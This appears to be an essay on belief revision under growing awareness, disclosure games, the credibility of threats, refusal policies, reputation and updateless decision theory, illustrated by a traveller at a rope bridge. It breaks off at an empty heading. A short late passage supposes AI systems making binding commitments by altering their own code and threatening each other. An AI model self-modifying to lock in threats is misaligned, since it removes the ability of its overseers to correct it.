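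Speakers often mention a new possibility and give evidence about it at the same time. *Unforeseen Evidence* (Piermont 2021) gives the example of a patient who has disease A with probability 1/2, and B or C with probability 1/4 each. The doctor says that C has two variants and that the test results rule out one of them. Piermont's rule is to extend the old beliefs to the longer list of possibilities and then apply Bayes' rule. If the patient divides C equally between its variants, the new probabilities are 4/7 for A, 2/7 for B and 1/7 for the remaining variant of C. A stays twice as likely as B, because the news had no bearing on either. But if the news rules out part of every possibility on the old list, Piermont's rule allows almost any new beliefs.

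Schipper shows that a little doubt about which account is right can also change the odds an agent gives to possibilities it already knew about. Suppose the traveller is 90% confident in an account on which 1% of such bridges have bad planks, and gives a 10% chance to a second account on which 10% do. The traveller always acts on whichever single account seems most probable. After hearing about the dam, the traveller can think of ten equally plausible ways to add floods to the first account, but only one way to add them to the second. Each version of the first account now has a probability of 9%, so the second account is the most probable at 10%, and the traveller takes the road. This can't happen to a traveller who averages over all the accounts, because that traveller's estimate for bad planks stays at 1.9% after the news.

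### Why the usual arguments don't settle it

An agent's awareness grows when it learns of a possibility it had never considered. *How Should your Beliefs Change When your Awareness Grows?* (Pettigrew, 2022) applies to this case six of the arguments philosophers give for updating on ordinary evidence by Bayes' rule. The six arguments support three different conclusions about how the agent should change its beliefs.

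Two of the arguments show that planning to follow Bayes' rule gives the best expected results, judged by the agent's present beliefs. To use them here, the agent would need probabilities for the different ways its awareness might grow. It can't have these, because considering a specific new possibility already means being aware of it. These arguments therefore don't rule out any response.

Two others show that an agent is certain to lose out unless its present belief is an average of the beliefs it might come to hold. This requirement rules out very little, because however wildly the traveller reacts to news of the dam, some equally wild reaction to another piece of news would balance it.

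The last two use the agent's old beliefs to evaluate possible new ones. If the agent has only split an old possibility into parts, it should leave the probability of the whole unchanged. If it has added something from outside the old list, the old beliefs can't be used to evaluate the new ones, so again any new beliefs are allowed.

Pettigrew thinks even the stricter result is often too strict. Suppose you know nothing about your friend Jan's politics and give probabilities of one third each to liberal, centrist and conservative. You then learn that there are two distinct kinds of liberal. You might reasonably give each of the four positions one quarter, as you would have if you had known about them from the start. You now consider Jan twice as likely to be a liberal as a conservative, which breaks the rule about old odds.

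Treating all possibilities as equally likely makes sense for somebody with no information, but it is risky when another agent lists the possibilities. A traveller who knew nothing about bridges might give "it holds" and "it fails" a probability of one half each. If a ferry owner then described three ways the bridge could fail, and the traveller treated all four possibilities as equally likely, the traveller's estimate of the chance of failure would rise to three quarters. A traveller who has watched people cross bridges has information about how often bridges hold, and so has no reason to assign equal probabilities.

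An agent that adds a possibility to its list has a clear reason to reconsider the probabilities it gave the others. If you give a probability of one third to each of three political positions Jan might hold, you should be willing to pay £1 for each of three bets, one per position, that pay £3 if Jan holds it. You can't gain from these bets. You break even if Jan holds one of the three positions, and you lose £3 if Jan turns out to be a leftist, which wasn't on your list.

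Pettigrew concludes that an agent's old beliefs guide it only as long as it still accepts them, and that discovering a new possibility can lead it to stop accepting them. The effect is usually local. A new possibility may make you rethink Jan's politics but give you no reason to rethink how many white rhinos are left. Roughly, he says, people abandon the old beliefs they would never have formed had they known of the possibility from the start. The traveller can test a belief this way by asking, "What would I have thought about this bridge if I had known about dams all along?" Whether commitments made before the discovery should survive it is a separate question.

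People seem to follow reverse Bayesianism in simple cases. *Reverse Bayesianism*, a paper from 2020, reports two preregistered experiments in which participants met events they had no reason to foresee. They did not systematically depart from the rule of keeping the old odds, but they also did not seem to have kept a catch-all for unknown events beforehand. The later version, *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2025), reports that people behaved differently when the whole situation might have changed, eventually giving up their model of the old world for a completely different one. This fits the counterexamples quite well, since there too the agent has reason to think that the old model had more wrong with it than one missing item.

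### What silence tells a listener

Without a rule for setting δ, the traveller might look for clues in the speaker's behaviour. One clue is that nobody mentioned the dam earlier. The toll keeper, who earns money when people cross, talked at length about the new cable and said nothing about dams.

A classic result in economics is that when speakers can keep quiet or be vague but can't lie, listeners assume the worst of silence. Halpern and Piermont illustrate it with restaurants that receive hygiene grades from A to F and can choose whether to display them. Restaurants with an A display it, so customers who see no grade can tell that it isn't an A. Restaurants with a B then display theirs too, so that customers don't confuse them with restaurants that have lower grades. The same reasoning applies to C and so on, until only restaurants with an F have no reason to display their grade. Customers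 who see no grade therefore assume, correctly, that it is an F.

In *Prudent Rationalizability in Generalized Extensive-Form Games*, Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2011) analyze a model by the economists Milgrom and Roberts in which a seller can prove that a product's quality lies within some range. A cautious buyer assumes that the true quality is at the bottom of that range, so the seller does best to prove that the quality is at least as high as it really is. The buyer therefore learns the true quality without a regulator having to require disclosure.

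The result fails if the buyer doesn't know there is anything to disclose. Heifetz and colleagues give the product a second feature that the buyer has never thought about. A seller will mention this feature if the product is good in that respect and say nothing if it is bad. When the seller says nothing, the buyer goes on valuing the product as though it were normal, just as a customer who has never heard of hygiene grades doesn't notice that one is missing from the window.

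So the toll keeper's silence about dams becomes informative only once the traveller knows about dams and can ask. If the toll keeper could easily prove that there is no dam upstream but changes the subject, the traveller should suspect that there is one.

### An experiment with unaware buyers

In *Disclosure under Unawareness*, Li and Schipper (2025) tested this theory with 804 participants at universities in the United States and China. They paired buyers with sellers for 15 rounds of a game. The seller knew whether a product's quality was 2 or 3 and sent the buyer a message, which could be vague but not false. The buyer then bought between one and four units, and the seller earned $4 per unit in the American version.

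In the 16th round, the product also had a feature, a or b, that affected its value. In half the sessions, both sides learned about the feature before the seller sent a message. In the other half, only the seller did, and the buyer found out only if the message mentioned it.

The important case is a product of quality 2 with feature a. A buyer gets 14 from one unit and 8 from two, but a buyer who doesn't know about the feature expects 16 from two. The seller earns twice as much from selling two units, so the theory predicts that the seller will keep quiet about the feature.

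| For a product of quality 2 with feature a | Buyer aware from the start | Buyer initially unaware |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the truth came out and the buyer acted on it | 53% | 27% |
| Sellers who mentioned the feature | 79% | 70% |
| Buyers who bought one unit, the best choice | 63% | 29% |

The second row shows that silence wasn't the main cause of the result in the first row, even though that result seems to support the theory. Most sellers told unaware buyers about the feature, against their own interests, and the small difference between the two groups of sellers could easily be chance. The result came from how the buyers responded, since only about 39% of the initially unaware buyers whose sellers told them about the feature went on to buy one unit. Li and Schipper think the news confused them.

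The feature was new to both groups of buyers in the 16th round, so its novelty alone doesn't explain the gap. Perhaps buyers found it harder to learn about the feature from the same message they had to interpret. Interviews after the first Chinese sessions also suggested that sellers had overlooked the text explaining that buyers didn't know about the feature. Li and Schipper made the text clearer, and in later sessions about 63% of sellers told unaware buyers, compared with 85% before. Each participant faced the situation only once, so the experiment can't show what practised sellers would do. Buyers couldn't have practised being unaware, because they would know about the feature after one round.

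The experiment therefore gives only weak evidence that speakers exploit listeners' unawareness, and better evidence that listeners handle new possibilities badly. A traveller who has just heard about the dam has good reason to stop and redo the calculation.

### What it means when somebody speaks up

A speaker's mention of a possibility can be strong evidence if the speaker and the listener want the same thing. Heifetz and colleagues analyse an example by the economist Ozbay, which can be adapted to the river. A traveller can cross the bridge, hire a boat or take the road. A warden either knows which of three kinds of conditions to expect or knows only that all three are equally likely. The traveller and the warden get the same payoffs, which are on a new scale here.

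| | Low water | High water | Strong wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Boat | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Road | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The traveller has only considered low water, and will cross if the warden says nothing. Suppose the warden says, "The water might be high." The traveller could still cross, thinking the warden knows it will be low, but a warden who knew that would have kept quiet, because the traveller was going to cross anyway and might hire a boat on hearing about high water. So the warden either knows the water will be high or thinks it might be. If the traveller considers only low and high water and thinks them equally likely, the boat is worth 2.5, the road 2 and the bridge 1.5. The traveller should therefore hire the boat whether the warden knows the water will be high or only thinks it might be.

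If the warden mentions only the wind, the traveller should still cross, because the bridge is at least as good as the alternatives in low water or wind. If the warden mentions both high water and wind, the traveller should take the road. A warden who knew exactly what to expect would have no reason to mention both, so all three conditions must be equally likely.

The traveller has learned a great deal from the warden's "might", but only by relying on the warden's knowledge and good will. A boat owner would mention high water whether or not the river was high, so the warning would have a likelihood ratio of 1. The traveller would learn from it only that high water is something people can think of.

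In *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness*, Francetich and Schipper (2025) ask which possibilities a better-informed party will choose to raise when interests conflict. For example, a customer who wants her house remodelled hires a contractor who knows his own costs. She offers him a menu of contracts, each with an amount of work and a price, but she has not thought of every level his costs might reach.

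If the customer has overlooked only high costs, a contractor with high costs will tell her about them, since otherwise none of her contracts would be worth accepting. Cheaper contractors may want to tell her too. Suppose there are three cost levels and she knows of the lower two. A contractor at either of these levels gains by mentioning the third, because he looks better by comparison and she has to pay him more to stop him from pretending that his costs are high. With more than three levels, a cheap contractor may not gain by mentioning higher costs, because the customer may become so focused on expensive contractors that she no longer offers a contract designed for him.

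If the customer has overlooked only the possibility of low costs, no contractor will mention it. Contractors with low costs prefer the generous contracts she already offers, and those with higher costs would look worse if she knew that low costs were possible. She therefore hears only about reasons why the work could be expensive.

A ferry owner is in a similar position, and will tell the traveller about floods, rot and lightning but not about the steel cable that engineers added last year. Even if each danger is real, the overall picture may be too gloomy. The traveller can ask the toll keeper what the ferry owner left out. Francetich and Schipper describe a more formal remedy by Pram and Schipper for several competing contractors. A mediator shares the possibilities that each contractor has revealed with all the others and lets everybody revise their bids, repeating this until nobody has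 anything to add.

### Choosing a starting figure

Once the traveller has a starting probability for the flood, they can use Bayes' rule again, and should take the road if the resulting probability is above about 5%. The result depends a good deal on the starting probability, as the table shows for an honest speaker whose warnings have a ratio of 18.

| Chance of a flood before the warning | Likelihood ratio needed to justify the road | Chance after a warning with a ratio of 18 | Better choice |
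|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 53 | 1.8% | Cross |
| 1% | 5.3 | 15.4% | Road |
| 3% | 1.7 | 35.8% | Road |

The starting figure should be the probability the traveller would have given before the stranger spoke, had they known about dams. This is hard to judge without bias afterwards. If the stranger's vivid account of a wall of water raises the starting figure from 0.1% to 1%, and the traveller then multiplies it by 18, they have counted that account twice.

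The traveller might improve on this guess by asking the stranger how often the dam opens and for how long. If it floods the bridge for 15 minutes a day, somebody who crosses at a random moment in 12 hours of daylight has about a 2% chance of meeting the water. Crossing is then worth about 7, so the traveller should cross even if everything the stranger said is true.

The answer may also give the traveller a new action. If the dam opens at noon every day, the traveller can cross at ten, or wait until the water has gone down. Crossing at either time is worth 9 again, so at noon it is better to wait than to take the road if the delay reduces that value by less than 5.

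## When should an agent give in to a threat, and when should it call the bluff?

The dam opens at noon whatever the traveller decides, but what the man sitting by the post does may depend on that decision. If he says, "Cross and I will cut the rope," he has probably thought about how travellers respond to threats, and he might not make them if travellers always ignored him. So the traveller has to estimate how likely he is to cut the rope and consider what giving in would teach people like him.

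### Three claims in one threat

The man claims that he can cut the rope, that he will cut it if the traveller crosses, and that he will leave the traveller alone otherwise. The traveller should judge these claims separately, because different evidence bears on each.

Whether the man can cut the rope is a physical question, which the traveller can investigate as they would a warning. If sawing through the rope takes five minutes and crossing takes one, the threat is empty however determined he is. But if the traveller had never considered that somebody could bring the bridge down from the near bank, the threat has exposed a gap in their transition model, even if the man is bluffing.

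Whether the man threatening to cut the rope will do so depends on his motives. If there is a 50% chance that his knife could get through in time and an 8% chance that he would use it, the chance of a cut rope is 4%. That is below the limit of about 5%, so the traveller should cross.

The third claim is easy to overlook. Suppose there is a 20% chance that he would cut the rope, which makes crossing worth −10.8. If there is also a 10% chance that his friends will attack the traveller on the road, and do as much harm as a fall, the road is worth −5.4 and is still better. If that chance is 16%, the road is worth −11.0, and the traveller gains nothing by obeying. Schelling makes this point about nuclear weapons in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A threat of massive destruction deters an enemy only if it comes with an implied promise not to destroy an enemy that complies.

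Anderson includes this restraint among five conditions that help make a threat credible. The other four are that people do carry out such threats or this speaker evidently could, that the speaker resembles those who have carried them out, that the listener can't easily escape or retaliate, and that such threats are rarely idle. A mugger seldom has to prove that he is serious because earlier muggers have carried out their threats, so a mugger who is bluffing can benefit from their violence.

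Anderson also points out that many threats would be self-defeating. Somebody who threatens to pick your pocket gives you a reason to hold on to your wallet. Similarly, a traveller with a companion could ask them to stand next to the man until the traveller is across.

### The robots on Mars

*Reaching agreements through argumentation* (Kraus, Sycara and Evenchik, 1998) gives logical rules that computer programs can use to make and evaluate threats. It illustrates them with robots on Mars, each collecting minerals for itself. In one example, a robot refuses to dig for another, which then threatens to break its antenna. In a second, a robot that has to dig in a dimly lit area asks a robot with a powerful camera to scan the ground. The camera robot refuses because scanning would take time from its own digging, and the first robot threatens to smash its lens.

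If the camera robot would rather lose the lens than the time, it should refuse even if the threat is real. If it would rather lose the time, it has to judge whether the other robot would carry out the threat. Kraus and colleagues suggest considering what the other robot would lose by doing so and how much it values its reputation. They treat a threat as always credible when it is "bounded", meaning that the speaker has already arranged to carry it out if the listener refuses.

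Under one of their formal rules, a threat is credible if the speaker cares more about getting what it asked for than about what it would lose by carrying out the threat. This explains why the digging robot might make the threat, but not why it would carry it out. Once the camera robot has refused, smashing its lens won't get the ground scanned and will destroy a camera the digging robot might want to borrow tomorrow. The speaker needs some other reason to punish a refusal it can no longer change, and on Kraus and colleagues' list, only reputation and prior arrangements could provide one.

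### What makes a threat strong

Amgoud and colleagues give three conditions for a strong threat, based partly on experiments in psychology. One is that the speaker must control the threatened act. For example, an author who threatens to have a journal editor committed to a psychiatric ward is unlikely to get a paper accepted. The researchers cite experiments by Ohm and Thompson (2004) in which threats of this kind had little effect.

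For a threat to be credible, carrying it out must also not harm the speaker. "If you don't behave, we will leave immediately" is more convincing from a mother who wants to go home than from one who has brought her child to an important meeting.

Finally, the threatened harm must not be too far out of proportion to the harm the listener's action would do to the speaker. In experiments by Verbrugge and colleagues (2004), a threat to ground a child for telling a brother that Santa doesn't exist was much more effective than a threat to return all the child's presents to the store. Rewards didn't have to be proportionate. People found a promise of $100 for good behaviour as credible as a promise of a cartoon, perhaps because a speaker who promises a reward is obliged to provide it.

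By these standards, the threat from the man by the post is weak. He meets the first condition if his knife is sharp, but he probably fails the second, because he would have to mend the bridge and might hang for murder. He also fails the third, because death is a severe penalty for crossing a river.

A threat that is probably a bluff can still be worth obeying if the threatened harm is great enough. Suppose the speaker threatened only to take the traveller's coat, and losing it would leave the traveller 10 worse off than taking the road. The traveller should then cross unless the threat was at least 33% likely to be real. The threat to cut the rope needs to be only 5% likely to be real, so it can work even if it is less than a sixth as believable. Schelling says that a threat is too large only if its size makes people disbelieve it, since the speaker never has to carry out a threat that succeeds.

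### Binding oneself in advance

Schelling uses "threat" only for an act that the speaker would prefer not to carry out when the time comes. A landowner who says he will call the police on a trespasser isn't making a threat in this sense, because he would want to call them anyway. All of Schelling's threats therefore fail Amgoud and colleagues' second condition, and he asks how anyone can make such a threat believable.

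He answers that speakers can change their own incentives beforehand. Suppose the man would lose 2 by cutting the rope. If he has boasted in the village that nobody will cross today, he will cut it if backing down would lose him 3 in reputation, but not if it would lose him only 1. He could also hand the knife to somebody who enjoys using it, or make it impossible for himself to stop. A driver who accelerates until he can no longer brake leaves the other driver with what accident lawyers call the "last clear chance" to avoid a crash.

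Whether an agent should give in to a threat depends on whether the other side has to carry it out, not on which side would suffer more. Schelling argued this against the game theorists Luce and Raiffa, who described a plausible threat as one that hurts the listener more than the speaker. He imagines somebody at breakfast who threatens to blow his brains out all over your new suit unless you give him the last slice of toast. He would suffer more than you, but you should still hand over the toast if he has arranged things so that he has to do it. Schelling also quotes a history of India about bards who protected shipments of treasure by threatening to wound or kill themselves if robbers approached. They were known to keep their word, so robbers generally left them alone.

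The listener can use similar methods, but only before the speaker is committed. If a police officer writes a car's number on a ticket that can't be altered before speaking to the driver, it is pointless for the driver to make threats. A racketeer can't extort protection money from someone he can't find. Showing disbelief may discourage someone who is still deciding whether to make a threat, but it is useless against someone who has already given up the ability to back down.

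If the threat fails, neither side gains from its being carried out, so both usually want the speaker to back down, but the speaker needs an excuse. If the man has said that nobody may cross "with a load", the traveller could put down the pack and argue that the threat no longer applies. Schelling advises speakers to leave no such room for interpretation, so a vaguely worded threat gives the listener some reason to suspect a bluff.

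A speaker can also divide a threat into smaller ones. Schelling suggests that if nobody would believe a country's threat to end all foreign aid, it could instead cut the aid slightly each time it is misused. The man could likewise cut one strand of the rope for each step the traveller takes. He loses little by cutting the first strand, and doing so gives the traveller good evidence that he will cut the second, while there is still time to turn back.

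### Signals of resolve, and their absence

Cutting a strand is a costly signal. Slantchev (2009), in *Feigning Weakness*, explains that such a signal has to be so costly or risky that a bluffer wouldn't send it even if it were certain to work. A bluffer who would gain 3 from keeping the traveller off the bridge wouldn't burn a cart worth 4 to prove he was serious. A smuggler with goods hidden on the far bank might gain 8, and would burn the cart if nothing else would convince the traveller.

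A threat can be serious even when the side making it has made no visible preparations to carry it out. Slantchev describes how American leaders, deciding in the autumn of 1950 whether to send their forces into North Korea, concluded that China was bluffing when it threatened to intervene, because it had not visibly mobilised its economy, prepared Beijing for air raids or sent large numbers of troops south. In late November the American command thought it faced at most about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers". China had secretly moved more than 300,000 soldiers into Korea, and they shattered the offensive that began on November 24.

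Slantchev's explanation is that a strong side has two conflicting aims. It wants to look strong so that it can get what it wants without fighting, but if there is a war, it wants its opponent to be unprepared. In his model, the opponent can mobilise extra forces before a war, which is worthwhile only against a strong side. Suppose winning the war is worth 100 to the opponent, mobilising takes resources worth 10, and mobilising reduces a strong side's chance of victory by 25 percentage points but a weak side's by only 5. The opponent should then mobilise only if it thinks the other side is more than 25% likely to be strong. A strong side may therefore imitate a weak one by making a modest demand. It gets a worse settlement if the opponent agrees, but has an advantage in the war if the opponent refuses.

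Whether a missing signal suggests a bluff depends on what the listener could do with the information. Showing the traveller a knife may prompt him to tie on a safety line, so the man threatening him has a reason to hide it if he doubts that the traveller will obey anyway. If the traveller can't take such a precaution, the man gains nothing by hiding the knife, and not seeing one is stronger evidence that he is bluffing.

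### A single meeting

Suppose the traveller and the man sitting by the bridge will never meet again, and nobody else will hear what happened. Before the man spoke, the traveller thought there was a 1% chance that he would cut the rope. Men who would cut it always threaten to do so first, and 10% of harmless men make the same threat as a bluff. The threat therefore has a likelihood ratio of 10, which raises the estimate to about 9%. This is above the 5% limit, so the traveller should take the road, even though the man is probably bluffing.

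This gives harmless men a reason to bluff. If more than about 19% of them bluffed, the estimate would fall below 5% and the traveller should cross. If they all bluffed, the traveller would learn nothing from the threat, and the estimate would return to 1%. So a traveller who hears the same threat at every bridge should mostly ignore it and consider how often people at bridges actually cut ropes.

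Suppose the man gains 3 if the traveller takes the road and loses 2 if he has to cut the rope. If the traveller obeys with probability x, a man who has committed himself to the threat expects 3x − 2(1 − x), or 5x − 2, which is positive only if x is more than 40%. A man who is bluffing expects 3x, because he walks away if the traveller crosses.

| Chance that the traveller obeys | Committed speaker's expected gain | Bluffer's expected gain |
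|---|---|---|
| 0% | −2.00 | 0.00 |
| 39% | −0.05 | 1.17 |
| 60% | 1.00 | 1.80 |
| 100% | 3.00 | 3.00 |

A traveller known always to refuse will deter a man who would have to carry out his threat. A bluffer gains nothing from such a traveller, but he also loses nothing by trying, so he isn't deterred. If he would feel even slightly foolish when the traveller walked past, though, he would have a reason to keep quiet.

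### Refusing as a policy

Being known to refuse also discourages future threats. *Factors of extortion scenarios* describes encouraging others to try extortion as the strongest effect of giving in. The traveller should therefore count the threats that refusal would prevent as well as those it would defeat.

Suppose a traveller who always obeys would receive 100 threats over a lifetime. Sixty come from calculating men, who commit themselves because they expect travellers to obey, and 36 come from bluffers. The other four come from men who will threaten and cut the rope whatever they know about the traveller. Obeying a threat leaves the traveller with 4, instead of the 9 that crossing is normally worth, and refusing a real one leaves the traveller with −90.

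| Speaker | Threats received by an obedient traveller | Effect of being known to refuse | Gain or loss compared with obeying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating | 60 | No threat, and a normal crossing | 60 × 5 = 300 |
| Bluffing | 36 | A threat, but a normal crossing | 36 × 5 = 180 |
| Undeterred | 4 | A threat, and a cut rope | 4 × −94 = −376 |

The policy gains 104 overall. With six undeterred men and 34 bluffers, it would lose 94. The traveller comes out ahead if fewer than about 5% of the men are undeterred. This is the same limit as in a single meeting, but the traveller now counts the 60 calculating men as harmless. Someone who faced one of these 100 threats without a reputation for refusing would have to count the calculating men as dangerous, because they have already committed themselves, and 64% of the threats would be real.

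So refusal works only if speakers know about the policy before they make a threat. If the traveller refused all 100 threats without having told anybody of the policy, the traveller would gain 180 from the 36 bluffs and lose 6,016 from the 64 real threats. Even when the policy is well known, all the losses come from the few occasions when somebody cuts the rope, and the traveller may not survive the first.

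Samin, in *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, recommends a less drastic policy, adapted from a story by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. The listener gives in at random, with a probability just low enough that the other side doesn't gain by threatening. Samin's example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. A driver gets 5 if only the other swerves, −100 in a crash, and 2 on average if they toss a coin to decide who swerves. If the other driver commits to going straight, Samin would swerve 97% of the time. The other driver then gets 1.85 on average, less than the 2 from tossing a coin. Samin would crash 3% of the time, compared with every time for a driver who never gave in.

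At the bridge, the traveller could obey 39% of the time, just rarely enough that making a committed threat isn't worthwhile. Against the same 100 men, this policy gains about 180 compared with always obeying, because the traveller is now on the bridge for only 61% of the real threats. But bluffers would now gain 1.17 each time they tried. Each extra bluff loses the traveller about 2 on average, so another 39 bluffs would cancel the policy's advantage over steady refusal. The policy works best against speakers who would have to carry out their threats, such as a driver who has locked the steering wheel.

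Samin says a listener who knows nothing about the speaker's payoffs should refuse. This is risky advice for the traveller, who might lose 94 and has no reason to think a stranger has heard of the policy.

### The chain store and its rivals

A man who lives beside the bridge will threaten many travellers, so he might cut the rope once as a lesson to the rest. Game theorists found this surprisingly hard to justify. In *The Chain Store Paradox*, Selten (1974) described a "disturbing disagreement" between plausible behaviour and game-theoretic reasoning.

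*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) describes a version of the problem in which a chain store faces a fixed number of possible rivals, one after another. Each rival decides whether to enter the market, and if it does, the store either tolerates it or starts a price war that hurts them both. When the last rival enters, the store has nobody left to deter, so it should tolerate the entry. The second-to-last rival knows this, and so knows that a price war now would not deter the last one, so it enters too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier rival, so they all enter and the store never fights.

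By this logic, twenty travellers who pass the bridge in one day could all ignore the man. Kreps and Wilson show that the argument fails if the rivals think there is even a small chance that the store is "strong", meaning that it prefers a price war to tolerating a rival. An ordinary store that tolerates one rival reveals that it isn't strong, and every later rival will enter. If it fights, later rivals still think it might be strong. When many rivals are still to come, deterring them is worth more to an ordinary store than it loses in one price war, so it would fight too. The early rivals realise this and stay out.

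In their worked example, the rivals think the store is 10% likely to be strong, and each would gain as much from entering unopposed as it would lose in a price war. A rival therefore stays out only if the risk of a price war is above 50%. All of them stay out until three are left. The third from last then enters, because an ordinary store would fight it only one time in three. Including the chance that the store is strong, the total risk of a price war is 40%.

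The man at the bridge fits this model. A traveller gains 5 by crossing safely and loses 94 if the man cuts the rope, and the man gains 3 or loses 2 as before. Suppose he mends the rope each time, every traveller hears what happened to the earlier ones, and there is a one in 1,000 chance that he is a fanatic who always cuts it. When n travellers remain, including the one deciding, that traveller should take the road if the chance that the man is a fanatic is above (5/99)ⁿ.

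| Travellers remaining | Chance of a fanatic above which to take the road |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1% |
| 2 | 0.26% |
| 3 | 0.013% |

A lone traveller should cross, because a 0.1% chance of meeting a fanatic is far too small to matter. If there are twenty travellers, the first eighteen should take the road instead, because even an ordinary man may well carry out the threat to make the others think he is a fanatic. So the traveller needs to know who else will hear about it if the man backs down.

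Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, similarly conclude that a price war against an early rival can be rational even if the war itself loses money, because the reputation it creates deters others. According to *Factors of extortion scenarios*, carrying out one threat does make the next more credible, but in most cases a reputation for making threats probably does the threatener more harm than good.

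The traveller may also have a reputation to protect. Kreps and Wilson analyse a second model, in which one rival has repeated chances to enter and the store is unsure whether the rival is tough. Each may then keep fighting, hoping the other will give up first, even if fighting will almost certainly hurt both in the short run. A traveller and a man who both refuse on principle to back down could end up in the same sort of contest.

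### Heeding warnings and refusing threats

These arguments suggest that an agent should heed warnings when they are probable enough and refuse threats as a matter of policy. Obeying a man with a knife may encourage others to threaten travellers, whereas avoiding a rotten plank doesn't make rotten planks more common.

The rule gives speakers a reason to disguise their threats. Schiller, in *Is that a threat?*, calls a threat covert if the speaker only hints at what he will do. In one of his examples, David and Hans are having lunch during a lawsuit, and Hans says he has to go and meet his lawyer. David, playing with a bottle of malt vinegar, tells him to be careful getting up in case some splashes in his eye. In another, a parent who doesn't want to go to the cinema tells a child that there might not be time for ice cream afterwards. Such speakers can deny that they threatened anybody. The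 man at the bridge could do the same by saying only that the old ropes tend to snap when strangers are on them.

To tell a warning from a threat, the traveller can ask whether the danger would disappear if the speaker went home. A rotten rope would still be rotten, and an honest speaker could point out the damage. This test doesn't work if the speaker is only a messenger. One reader of Samin's essay suggested that a threatener could send a subordinate with no authority to negotiate. If the subordinate says "my master will cut the rope", that is a warning, but a traveller who heeds it still gives in to the master's threat. The rule therefore has to apply to whoever is behind the danger, and the traveller may not know who that is.

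The traveller might also refuse to give in to something that isn't extortion. Another reader asked whether somebody who never gives in to threats should refuse to swerve for a boulder, and a third warned against ignoring "pay your mortgage or we'll repossess your house". Samin replied that such a person should swerve for a natural boulder and pay the mortgage. A lender repossesses houses to get its money back, and would do so even if this frightened nobody into paying. Samin's policy applies to people who would do the harmful act only to influence the listener.

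This distinction is less clear for punishments. Samin thinks punishing crime purely as a deterrent would not work on sufficiently intelligent agents. A reader objected that a state has good reason to punish one smart criminal to discourage others, so the criminal would be unwise to ignore the threat. The chain-store model supports this objection, since a store known to face many future rivals can have a strong reason to fight the first.

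A deeper objection is that refusal looks rather like a threat. The traveller is telling the man, "If you threaten me, I will cross anyway, and you will have to back down or lose 2 by cutting the rope." This meets Amgoud and colleagues' definition, because the man's threat is bad for the traveller and the traveller's response is bad for the man. The traveller can reply that they wanted to cross before the man said anything, whereas he didn't want to cut the rope until he saw a way to profit from it. This is a good reason to blame him for what happens. But if the threat is real, a traveller who crosses is also harming them both in order to influence other people.

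Refusal isn't guaranteed to work either. Another reader of Samin's essay pointed out that just as listeners can ignore threats so that speakers stop making them, speakers can ignore refusals so that listeners stop refusing. If both do this, the man cuts the rope with the traveller on it. Listeners may have an advantage if they can cooperate, for example if all the travellers in the district agree to refuse, but speakers may have advantages too.

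The stakes at the bridge favour the man, who risks 2 to gain 3, while the traveller risks 94 to save 5. Refusing makes more sense when the threatened harm is smaller. If the man threatens only to take the traveller's coat, the traveller is better off being known to refuse, unless more than a third of such men would carry out the threat anyway.

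## Should a refusal to give in to threats survive learning something new?

A traveller known for refusing to give in to threats receives fewer of them, but has to decide to refuse before meeting the people this is meant to deter. Suppose the traveller adopted this policy believing that anyone who makes a threat wants something and will consider what he would lose by carrying it out. Then a man at a rope bridge threatens to cut the rope if the traveller crosses. He explains that his sect forbids strangers to cross the river, and that he would rather hang than let one pass. The traveller had never imagined such a person, and might have chosen a different policy if they had.

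### Keeping to an earlier plan

An updateless agent follows the policy it would have chosen at the outset, even when a later observation makes another action look better. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) discusses the standard example, counterfactual mugging (UDT stands for updateless decision theory). A being called Omega tosses a fair coin and asks you for $100 if it lands tails. If it lands heads, Omega works out whether you would have paid on tails, and gives you $10,000 if so. Once you have seen tails, paying just loses you $100. But before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of half of $10,000 minus half of $100, or $4,950, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of zero, so an updateless agent pays.

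Omega is hypothetical, but people often deal with others who can guess what they will do. In an example from *On Functional Decision Theory*, Stormy has found out about an indiscretion of Donald's and is thinking of blackmailing him. If she demands money and he refuses, his secret and her blackmail both become public, and both of them suffer. Once she has made the demand, he does better to pay. She can work this out, so she makes the demand. An updateless Donald would choose the policy that is best as judged from before she decided. That policy is to refuse, because she will foresee his refusal and leave him alone. Like the traveller's policy of refusing, Donald's works only if Stormy can predict what he will do.

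### The race to commit first

Agents can use predictable commitments to make demands as well as to resist them, which gives them a reason to commit early. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) considers agents that care only about the expected consequences of their actions, not about how the situation arose. He calls them both bullies and cowards because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and give in to credible threats themselves unless the damage to their reputation would be too great. If two of them play Chicken, the first to commit by throwing out the steering wheel wins.

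An agent commits "first" if the other learns of its commitment while still free to respond, regardless of which committed earlier in time. An agent that thinks carefully about its opponent may work out what the opponent has committed to, and can then only adapt to it. So each has a reason to commit before thinking much, when it knows least. Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making a great many commitments at once.

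Two agents may also make commitments without knowing about each other. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies but define bullying differently. One counts it as bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other counts it as bullying to demand more than the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Suppose they are dividing 100 acres, and one can farm all 100 but the other only 50. The Nash solution gives them 50 acres each, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives about 67 to the first and 33 to the second. If each has committed to the rule that favours it, together they demand about 117 acres, and each thinks the other is the bully.

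Kokotajlo expects AI systems to be more prone to this than people, because a program can bind itself by altering its own code. When he first heard of updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, but he was later glad he hadn't been able to commit to anything. He thinks commitment races might be a big problem.

Waiting also has disadvantages. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that some deals benefit everyone only while the parties share their uncertainty. For example, two farmers might agree before the season starts to share any losses from hail, but not once they know whose fields were hit.

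### Alice's game of Chicken

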